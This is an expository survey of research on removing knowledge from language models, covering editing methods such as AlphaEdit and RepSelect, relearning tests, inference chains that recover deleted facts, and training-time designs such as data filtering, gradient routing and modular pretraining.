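AlphaEdit applies the protective deletion on a large scale. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start with the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, which stand in for everything the model should keep. They find the directions that these keys hardly use, and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a key lying along those directions. Every edit then has the form

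W′ = W + ΔP

where Δ is the change that gives the new answers. P turns each protected key into approximately zero, so the layer's output for those facts stays almost the same. With a single protected fact B, P·kA is exactly the vector q from the algebra above.

Fang and colleagues' method protects other keys only approximately. A layer in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 coefficients, so 100,000 keys can easily use every direction at least a little. The method therefore treats a direction as free to edit if its measured use falls below a small threshold. It also penalizes large edits, so a fact whose key lies almost entirely in the protected directions changes only in part.

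In one experiment, researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, then checked both the new answers and the answers about similar subjects, which the edits were not meant to change.

| Method | New answer preferred | Similar subjects answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but the edited model still lost more than a fifth of its correct answers about similar subjects. The Wikipedia sample may not include these subjects, whose keys are the most likely to overlap with the edited subject's key. When the edit removes dangerous knowledge, the similar subjects would be the harmless parts of the same science.

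Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the main experiments and got nearly the same results, apart from one measure of text consistency. When they went past the original limit of 3,000 edits, performance deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer model families, whose layers differ in design from the ones it was built for. Large numbers of edits also weakened refusals of unsafe requests, so a developer who used thousands of edits to remove dangerous facts could damage this safeguard in the process.

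All these tests measure replacement, not removal. In LACUNA, which did test removal, AlphaEdit found the planted weights no more often than chance.

### Strong and weak directions

To unlearn a forget set, a developer needs to know which directions it shares with harmless text. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B using hazardous biology text from WMDP and ordinary biology text from the web. They recorded the vectors entering the MLP in layer 10 as the model read the hazardous text, and ranked directions by how much those vectors varied along them. They then measured how much the vectors for the ordinary text varied along the same directions.

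| Rank of direction | Share of hazardous text's variation | Share of ordinary text's variation | Ordinary text's share per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 0.18% |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 0.09% |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 0.05% |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Each of the ten strongest directions accounts for more than ten times as much of the ordinary text's variation as a direction ranked below 300, so changing a strong direction is much more likely to affect ordinary biology. When Sondej and colleagues scored directions against the vocabulary, the strong ones corresponded to general terms such as "virus" and "infection" and to common words such as "the" and "in". They report in their main text that the top 50 directions account for 36.4 percent of the ordinary text's variation, which seems inconsistent with the 14 percent that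 the table gives for the top 100.

They call the weak directions specific to the forget set, but their own figures suggest that the strong directions are more specific to it. Hazardous text varied about four times as much as ordinary text along the strongest directions, but only 1.4 times as much along the weakest in the table. In three other models, the weakest directions they analysed responded more to ordinary text than to hazardous text. The figures better support the claim that ordinary text varies little along any one weak direction, so a developer can change that direction with little effect on how the model handles ordinary text.

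Existing methods mostly change the strong directions. Sondej and colleagues took the part of each method's weight change that fell within the directions they had analysed and calculated how much of it lay in the top 50. The share was 33 to 41 percent for the older unlearning methods and about 6 percent for their own method, RepSelect. When they retrained the original model on hazardous text, the share was 34 percent. These figures come from one layer and exclude changes outside the analysed directions, but they fit the earlier evidence that retraining most readily restores the directions that unlearning changed.

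A more direct test supports the idea. The team restricted unlearning to one band of directions at a time, then retrained the model. Changes to weaker bands generally removed more, and retraining recovered less of it. In one combination, Qwen3.5-9B with replies about animal abuse, changes to the strong bands removed more at first, but retraining undid more of the change.

Harmless facts show the same sharing. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine of 0.84 with the gradient for another country's capital, but 0.07 to 0.10 with the gradients for facts such as what water contains. A small step that removes the fact about France would therefore also damage the fact about the other capital. If 0.84 were the cosine c between two keys, a deletion that protects the other fact would be 1.8 times the size of one that doesn't.

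In a related experiment, the team tried to make a model unlearn France's capital without harming its knowledge of Spain's, using Italy's to predict where the harm would occur. Blocking individual weights missed much of the damage, which was spread along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. Blocking whole rows and columns reduced the damage to knowledge of Spain's capital from 33 to 5 percent of the intended effect on France's. This is one reason to describe shared content by directions instead of single weights.

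### How RepSelect works

RepSelect removes most of the strong directions from the weight change before applying it. It treats each MLP weight matrix separately, in five steps:

1. It trains a small set of temporary extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on the forget set for one pass, so that the model readily produces the unwanted content.
2. With the adapter in place, it goes through the forget set once and adds up the gradients that would make the model worse at predicting it.
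3. It finds the 512 strongest directions in that total gradient, on both the input side and the output side of the matrix.
4. It shrinks the gradient along each of these directions. A direction of strength λ is multiplied by λmin / λ, where λmin is the weakest of the 512 strengths, once for each side.
5. It discards the adapter and changes the weights in a single step, along what remains of the gradient.

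Suppose a gradient has three directions with strengths 50, 5 and 1. Shrinking on the input side multiplies them by 1/50, 1/5 and 1, which leaves all three at 1. Shrinking on the output side multiplies them by the same numbers again, which leaves 0.02, 0.2 and 1, so the direction that was strongest is now the weakest.

The strongest directions of the forget set stand in here for the directions that harmless text needs. Later tests by Sondej and colleagues favoured measuring harmless text directly. In these tests, they took the directions from the retain set and divided by the square of each direction's strength, which brings the method closer to AlphaEdit. On facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, the removed answers had a probability of 23.8 percent after retraining when the directions came from the retain set, compared with 37.5 percent when they came from the forget set. The team now recommends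 the newer version, although its main results come from the original one.

### How well RepSelect's removals last

The main comparison covered three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and five kinds of content: hazardous biology, computer security, facts about real people, replies about animal abuse, and flattery of the user. The five competing methods were gradient difference, NPO (negative preference optimization), SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. Every method had the same disruption budget, a limit on how far the edited model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text could move from the original model's. The team then ran the relearning test, retraining each model for ten passes on material from the same domain and recording the highest probability it gave to the removed answers.

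In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered that probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method, with a median of 10 times. The table gives the probabilities for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After retraining on other hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After retraining on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
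| With weights rounded to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

After the hardest test, RepSelect's reduction was 13 points, compared with 2 for NPO. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.8 percent. The word overlap between its free-form answers and the correct answers fell from 28.3 to 16.9 percent in the worst case after retraining, while the best competing method reduced it to 25.2 percent.

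The ratios look large partly because the budget was tight. NPO had removed hardly anything before retraining began, and dividing by a very small effect gives a large number. The team checked this by varying the budget a hundredfold. Every competitor stayed above 11 percent after retraining, while RepSelect went from 7.7 percent at the tightest budget to 0.5 percent at the loosest. At the two loosest settings, RepSelect also lost general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 71.3 percent to 61.4 and then 49.4 on the scale used in that experiment.

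Sondej and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why retraining should recover little. Suppose that unlearning avoids the k strongest directions completely, and that retraining changes the weights in proportion to the forget set's gradient, whose strengths are σ₁, σ₂ and so on down to σₙ. The share of the retraining change that can reach the unlearned part is then

ε = (σₖ₊₁² + … + σₙ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

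With strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1, and k = 2, the share is 2/15, or about 13 percent. In practice RepSelect only shrinks the strong directions, and someone retraining the model doesn't have to follow the forget set's gradient. So the team also tried retraining the model only along the weak directions. This raised the biology answers to 2.7 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for ordinary retraining.

The WMDP experiments show durable removal of listed facts, 189 of them in biology, but did not test removal of hazardous facts that a developer failed to list. The forget set contained reworded statements of every test fact, and the team held those facts out only from retraining. The team also kept only questions with answers under 60 characters, which leaves out longer explanations. The method changes MLPs but not attention heads, which also store some facts. The team chose each method's settings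 by how well it withstood retraining, then reported the average of the ten best settings out of 30. This makes every method look better, but the median settings gave the same ranking.

### Varying the overlap itself

If removal damages other knowledge because of shared directions, it should do less damage in a model with fewer of them. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by changing only the model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, and treated all biology articles, about 3.7 percent of the text, as the knowledge to remove.

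The researchers steered what the model learned from biology articles into a small group of weights during 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training steps. As this share increased, the model's final-layer vectors for biology and for other text moved further apart. The mixing of the two kinds of text, which the researchers call entanglement, decreased on three separate measures, with the biggest change between 40 and 60 percent.

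They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared how much other knowledge the models lost for the same amount of forgetting. With a weighted form of gradient ascent, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much as the most entangled one. With RMU the ratio was similar, but the losses were tiny for every model, and the model with 20 percent of steps treated did as well as the least entangled ones. The third method trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. With this method, the most entangled model lost only about 1.3 times as much as the least entangled ones, and the error ranges overlapped.

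Subjects close to biology are a harder test because the unlearning methods did not explicitly protect them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much harm to medicine, chemistry and earth science in the most entangled model. The harm from RMU followed no clear order across the models.

This is better evidence than comparisons between easy and hard forget sets, where the data differ as well. It still does not isolate the effect of entanglement, because the training method also concentrated biology in fewer weights. Either change could have made removal easier, even though Wybitul and colleagues did not give the unlearning methods the location of those weights. They also measured entanglement between whole subjects, not between single facts. They ran no relearning test, so the experiment does not show how long the forgetting lasts.

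### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a perfect deletion, which changes no other output, removes only one association. Suppose a developer erases "Mountain A consists of granite" but leaves "Mountain A is in the Grey Range" and "Every mountain in the Grey Range consists of granite". The model, or a person who asks it for both facts, can still work out the rock type. The edit worked as intended, since the two remaining facts have their own keys and values.

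*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that can lead back to a removed fact: following a chain of facts, applying a general rule to a particular case, using another name for the same thing, combining several conditions, ruling out the alternatives, and reasoning backwards from something that did not happen. For example, a model could infer that Mountain A is granite if it still stores the facts that the mountain must be granite, basalt or chalk and that it is neither basalt nor chalk.

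Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. They taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules for deduction. For example, if Wyatt's father is Xavier and Camila's husband is Xavier, then Wyatt is Camila's child. To remove that conclusion, a developer must also remove at least one of the two facts it follows from. It may also follow from other facts, and removing some facts requires removing more than ten others. There is usually more than one smallest set of facts to remove, so the researchers compared each result with the set it matched best.

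One study tested four unlearning methods on 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could make a model forget the target fact itself with little other loss, but no method removed at least 80 percent of the facts that needed removing while keeping at least 80 percent of the rest. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B did best, removing 75 percent of the facts that needed removing when it had to keep 80 percent of the others. Most of the unintended loss fell on other family relationships, the facts most similar to the target. The models learned these facts through fine-tuning, so real dangerous facts may be even harder to remove.

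Removing every fact that supports a target fact can destroy a whole area of knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. The method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target and checks that each chain supports it. It then removes the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total confidence, as measured by the model's confidence in each fact.

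Suppose the model can infer that Mountain A has granite through two chains of facts, and both begin with "Mountain A is in the Grey Range", which the model holds with confidence 0.9. It holds the second facts in the chains with confidences 0.6 and 0.7. Removing either the shared fact or both second facts would break both chains. The method removes the shared fact because its confidence of 0.9 is lower than the second facts' total of 1.3.

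Wang and colleagues score the result by the confidence in each chain's least certain fact. If that confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the chain scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A chain with a wrong answer scores 1. The table shows results for 100 target facts, using NPO combined with training on a retain set. "Nearby facts" is the share of related answers that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts |
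|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest breaking set | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

In Gemma, removing all the supporting facts broke almost every chain but changed four out of five nearby answers. Removing only a minimal set preserved most of those answers but left many chains usable. This approach also broke chains less effectively as the number of targets grew. In Qwen, its average score for broken chains across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search misses more chains for the later targets, which have fewer known chains. They did not retrain the models afterwards, so the facts in the broken chains may be suppressed rather than erased.

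Removal can look more successful than it is if the model barely knew some of the facts to begin with. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that models often hold rare or specialized facts with little certainty, and that tests that ignore this overstate what unlearning achieved. Dangerous facts are often rare and specialized, so tests of their removal may be prone to this error.

The facts that support a dangerous conclusion may not be separable from harmless content. Nobody has published a comparable test on hazardous knowledge, but much of what leads to a dangerous conclusion in biology or computer security is likely to be ordinary science that students and doctors need. The model's confidence in a fact is a poor guide to the fact's usefulness, so choosing which facts to remove by low confidence might remove something useful that the model happens to know badly. Removing the supporting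 facts makes the model worse at answering harmless questions, while keeping them leaves the risk that the model or its user will combine them to reach the dangerous conclusion.

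## Can a model be trained so that its dangerous facts are easier to remove?

All the removal methods so far start from a finished model, in which ordinary training has already spread each fact over weights that other facts also use. A developer who controls the training can also keep dangerous text out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from that text to a few weights and delete those weights afterwards. A third option is to keep facts in a separate part of the model, which the developer could replace when a fact must be removed.

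### Leaving the text out

O'Brien and colleagues devised their stricter versions of the WMDP biology test to find out how well data filtering works. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others only on text that passed a filter for hazardous biology.

The filter had to use little computation per document because the training data contain hundreds of millions of documents. The first stage searched for keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two keywords and stayed in. In the second stage, a small classifier scored the rest, and the team removed those above a threshold. For most of the training, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, 8.4 percent of the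 total. They compared the keyword search alone with both stages together only in the last phase, which used 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

The team then ran the hardest version of the relearning test, training the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models treated with the best methods applied after training. Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged, as one would expect if their weights held little of that knowledge. In an RMU model, by contrast, training on school mathematics had revived it. The team found no loss of ability in the filtered models on MMLU questions outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

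A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract and very hard without it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering therefore removed stored content but left intact the machinery for finding and repeating an answer. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues similarly preserved performance on open-book questions.

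For comparison, the team also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its vectors on dangerous text are at right angles to the original ones. These models failed the questions even when the prompt included the abstract, so circuit breaking seems to disrupt reading as well as recall. It also made filtered models more resistant to other attempts to elicit the knowledge, but no model resisted retraining combined with abstracts in the prompt.

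Adding false information did not help. The team had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed the result into the last phase of training, but the models' scores often went up, perhaps because text that sounded like biology taught them to exploit the multiple-choice format. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In studies that filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies.

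O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is a small amount of training in absolute terms. They expect that someone trying to restore the knowledge would find it harder to get good data than to do the training, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make.

### Training against the removed text

Text that a filter has removed can still be useful in training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of four sizes on web text with medical documents filtered out, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

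| Model size (millions of weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the gradient ascent multiplied the retraining needed by 20 and barely worsened prediction of ordinary web text. Answers to biology questions got somewhat worse than with filtering alone. The advantage was smaller on medical questions than on medical papers. By the end of the retraining, the models did no worse on the medical questions than models trained with individual medical words filtered out.

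Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in the work on hazardous biology, where models withstood 305 million tokens of retraining, but the two results measure different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering a question about hazardous biology requires a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi also chose whichever retraining settings worked fastest for each model. Their table is good evidence that gradient ascent adds resistance, but it gives little information about how many facts a filtered model is missing.

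### Confining what the text teaches

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard a lot of good text.

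Gradient routing lets the model read the dangerous text but restricts where it learns from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train the whole model, but let dangerous text update mainly the extra neurons in those layers.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on harmless text to repair any damage.

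Suppose the developer gives the mountain model a third neuron, C, before training. When a sentence says that Mountain A consists of granite, the whole network predicts the last word, but training changes only neuron C. Neuron C then learns the key (1, 0, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 1, 0). The extraction head learns from sentences about other mountains. Deleting neuron C removes the granite fact without changing the head.

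The separation between dangerous facts and general ability is less clean in real models. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. After a short repair on web text and a short retraining on two biology documents, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. So the deletion initially damaged the model's general ability, and a smaller gap specific to biology remained after the retraining. The gap was nearly the same when the team excluded the 20 routed words, which suggests that the neurons had learned more of the subject than those words.

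Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the extra neurons predict a dangerous fact well, another sentence with the same fact produces little loss, so it hardly changes any other weight. If neuron C already gives "granite" a probability of 0.95, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, compared with about 3 at a probability of 0.05. A sentence that the developer forgot to label therefore does much less harm than it would with filtering, where it would train the whole model.

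The team tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees or forests. When the team labelled only some of these, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of them. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. When every story in the forget set was labelled, filtering withstood retraining best. Results depended strongly on settings such as which neurons to use.

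### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and handles text in one of three ways.

| Label | Weights that help predict the text | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Only those set aside |
| Harmless | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |
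| None | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Because the rule for harmless text trains the model to work without these weights, deleting them does less damage. Text that the classifier cannot label with confidence stays unlabeled, and the model trains on it in the normal way.

The original gradient routing blocked the error signal at a layer's output, which also disturbed the updates to earlier layers and still let some output weights learn from dangerous text. Selective gradient masking lets the signal pass through the whole network, then cancels only the changes to the protected weights.

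To measure how much gets past the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one case the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, and after deletion it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second number to the first, called leakage, was about 0.7 percent. With filtering, leakage is always 100 percent because every missed token trains the model normally. For the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed at 2 percent or less even when 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew. When the team measured gradients without masking, Spanish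 text still changed mainly the reserved weights, which is direct evidence for absorption. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words.

Biology is a harder case. As in the entanglement experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, the team trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated the biology articles as dangerous. They compared selective gradient masking with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The middle columns below convert each model's loss into computation, so 38 percent means that an ordinary model would do equally well on that subject with 38 percent less training.

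| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Other subjects | Retraining needed to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Broad filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |

The values for other subjects are negative with the filters because those models were trained on more text about everything else, using the computation that filtering saved. The effect of RMU on an ordinary model lasted for only 13 million tokens of retraining.

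Masking resisted retraining as well as the broad filter and kept much more of the neighbouring science. Its advantage over the narrow filter was slight, and it disappeared when the team compared models that were equally good at other subjects. In that comparison, the masked model also recovered its biology knowledge faster at first than the narrowly filtered one, so masking had probably removed some of that knowledge only superficially. Removing articles about the military gave a similar pattern.

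A developer could also keep the undeleted version for trusted users, such as medical researchers. In the main experiment, that version would have served them poorly, because it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model with 85 percent less training. Confining biology to so few weights had stopped the model from learning it properly. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, the model's biology matched that of an ordinary model with 30 percent less training before deletion and 88 percent less after it. The developer has to trade off how well the full model knows the subject against how completely deletion removes it.

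### One module for each dangerous subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several subjects in one model. Each layer has a large core MLP that is always on and a small extra MLP, or module, for each subject. The layer's output is

output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if the developer switches module i on and 0 if not. This resembles a mixture of experts, but the label on the training text determines which module learns, and there is no router.

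Their main model had 800 million weights and modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. To let the modules build on general knowledge, the team let half of the specialist text batches update the core as well. Even so, the model with some modules switched off performed about the same on every subject as a model trained on filtered data. A single training run produced five models with different combinations of subjects, which would have taken five runs with filtering. Switching on several modules together did no harm.

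The modular model's advantage was clearest when half of the training text had no labels. Each model's score was the amount of ordinary training that would give the same loss on the removed subjects, as a fraction of the full model's training. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered models 0.85. Even a well-filtered model scores far above zero, because general language skill helps it predict any text.

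When the labels were complete, a simpler method worked as well as routing. The team trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and added a small LoRA adapter for each subject. A developer with reliable labels may therefore not need routing, though the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once.

Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion weights. Larger models without a subject's module fell further behind on that subject and resisted retraining better, as larger filtered models did. However, Roland and colleagues did only one run at each of the two largest sizes and retrained on only about half a million tokens. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, but only in adapters on top of a frozen model. This can confine what a model learns after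 pretraining, such as an unwanted behavior, but it doesn't move the facts learned during pretraining.

### Swapping the part that holds the facts

In the designs above, facts that nobody has marked as dangerous still spread through the model in the usual way. A more radical design keeps all facts in a dedicated part of the model. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) and its sequel, *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), give calculations for building an MLP that holds a given list of facts and for using it inside a transformer.

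For a key k and a list of possible answers, each with its own vector, an MLP stores a fact if its output lines up better with the right answer's vector than with any other. The gap is the margin:

margin = (output · right answer) − (output · best wrong answer)

The simplest way to store facts is to add one term per fact, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ and so on, where vᵢ is the answer for key kᵢ. Suppose the keys for Mountain A and Mountain B have length 1 and cosine c, and the vectors for "granite" and "basalt" are at right angles. The output for Mountain A is then granite + c × basalt, so granite's margin over basalt is 1 − c, or 0.4 when c = 0.6. This overlap makes editing hard, and with thousands of facts the unwanted contributions add up.

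An MLP can reduce the overlaps between keys. The construction in *MLPs are Hebbians* multiplies two random projections of the key, which roughly squares every overlap. A cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.36, for a margin of 0.64, and a cosine of 0.1 becomes 0.01. For evenly spread keys and answers, the number of weights needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F × log F, and no design can make it grow more slowly.

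A margin just above zero is too small in a transformer, because attention delivers a slightly inexact version of the key. In experiments by Garcia and colleagues, a transformer could use the stored facts only once the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that packing more facts into an MLP makes the MLP harder for the transformer to use.

To test editing, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text about books and their authors. Its MLP already held the facts and stayed frozen, so the rest of the model only had to learn to use it. They then changed 10 percent of the facts, trained a new MLP on the revised list, and swapped it in without adjusting anything else. The editing score combines success on the changed facts, the unchanged facts, and reworded prompts.

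| Method | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Swapping the MLP | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit, the best of the other editing methods | 0.550 |

The model's perplexity on text that did not involve the facts rose by about 2 percent. When the team calculated the MLP's weights directly instead of training them, swapping still scored above 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the best competing method in that setting. In the 2025 version of the work, swapping increased the loss on other text by about 3 percent and scored about twice as high as earlier editing methods.

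The near-perfect score suggests that the rest of the transformer had not memorized the authors, which makes this the closest result so far to the clean division in the two-mountain model. To remove a dangerous fact, the developer would build an MLP from a list that omits it. However, the experiments changed answers instead of deleting them, and they relied on a complete list of facts, which nobody has for a large language model. Real models also look up facts over several layers, and Garcia and colleagues leave questions that chain facts together for later work.

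### Removing one source at a time

A developer who has no list of facts can work from a list of documents instead. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) does this by giving each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own set of neurons. Every MLP layer in the 1-billion-weight model has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. The article's title determines a random choice of 100 neurons from the pool, and the rest of the pool is off while the model processes the article. Two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000, or 1.25, pool neurons.

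Facts separate into shared and article-specific neurons without any labels. The shared neurons receive updates from every article, many of them conflicting, while an article's own neurons receive far fewer. A fact that appears in only one article is therefore learned first in that article's neurons. Once they predict it well, little loss remains to train the shared neurons on it. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

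The developer removes an article by no longer using its set of neurons. The experimenters imitated this by switching on the most similar article's set instead. They scored each fact by dividing the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. Scores for facts found only in the removed article mostly fell close to zero, while scores for facts that other articles shared hardly changed. Some article-specific facts survived, but a model retrained without the article also got those right, presumably by inference. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the shared facts as fast as the specific ones.

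Ghosal and colleagues also removed the Harry Potter books as a single source. Retraining undid gradient-based unlearning of the books in fewer than ten steps, but did not undo this removal. The model did as well as an ordinary transformer on standard language tests.

If several sources state a dangerous fact, this design stores it in the shared neurons, and removing one source leaves it there. To remove it, the developer would have to treat the whole subject as one source, which means labelling text after all. Switching off a source's neurons also only suppresses what they store, since the weights remain and the title is enough to find the neurons again. Setting the neurons to zero would be closer to erasure, but each pool neuron serves around 75,000 articles. By the same arithmetic, permanently deleting about 55 articles would wipe out half the pool. The method is therefore better suited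 to a company that keeps its weights private and gets many small removal requests than to one that publishes its weights.

Facts could also be stored outside the network, in a database that the model searches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered text and attach a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The open-book results make this plausible, because filtered models can use what they read. Deleting an entry would remove the fact only if the model had never learned it in training. A model trained in the ordinary way could still answer from memory. In the experiments described earlier on a built-in memory of experts and a router, the researchers switched off all the experts at once, which is much cruder than deleting one entry.

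### What the developer must decide in advance

Each design moves a decision from the end of training to the beginning.

| Design | What the developer must settle before training | Largest model trained this way from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Which text is dangerous | 6.9 billion weights |
| Filtering with gradient ascent (Glarou and Jaggi) | Which text is dangerous, and which of it to train against | 1 billion |
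| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Which subjects get a module, and labels for at least part of their text | 5 billion |
| Neurons for each source (Ghosal and colleagues) | What counts as one source | 1 billion |
| Replaceable MLP (Garcia and colleagues) | Which facts the MLP holds | One layer |

A developer may learn that a subject is dangerous only after training has finished, and one who relied on filtering or modules would then have to use unlearning. Giving each source its own neurons lets the developer wait longest before choosing what to remove, but it removes whole sources rather than individual facts.

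Every model in the table is smaller than the 8-billion-weight Llama models used in many of the unlearning studies. Only the filtering experiment tested models on questions about hazardous biology after heavy retraining. Most of the others relied on loss, and Shilov and colleagues say their models are too small for a WMDP score to mean much. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later chatbot training would weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

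Like unlearning, these designs do not stop a model from inferring dangerous conclusions from ordinary science. Cloud and colleagues point out that a filter broad enough to prevent such inferences could leave the model useless at biology.
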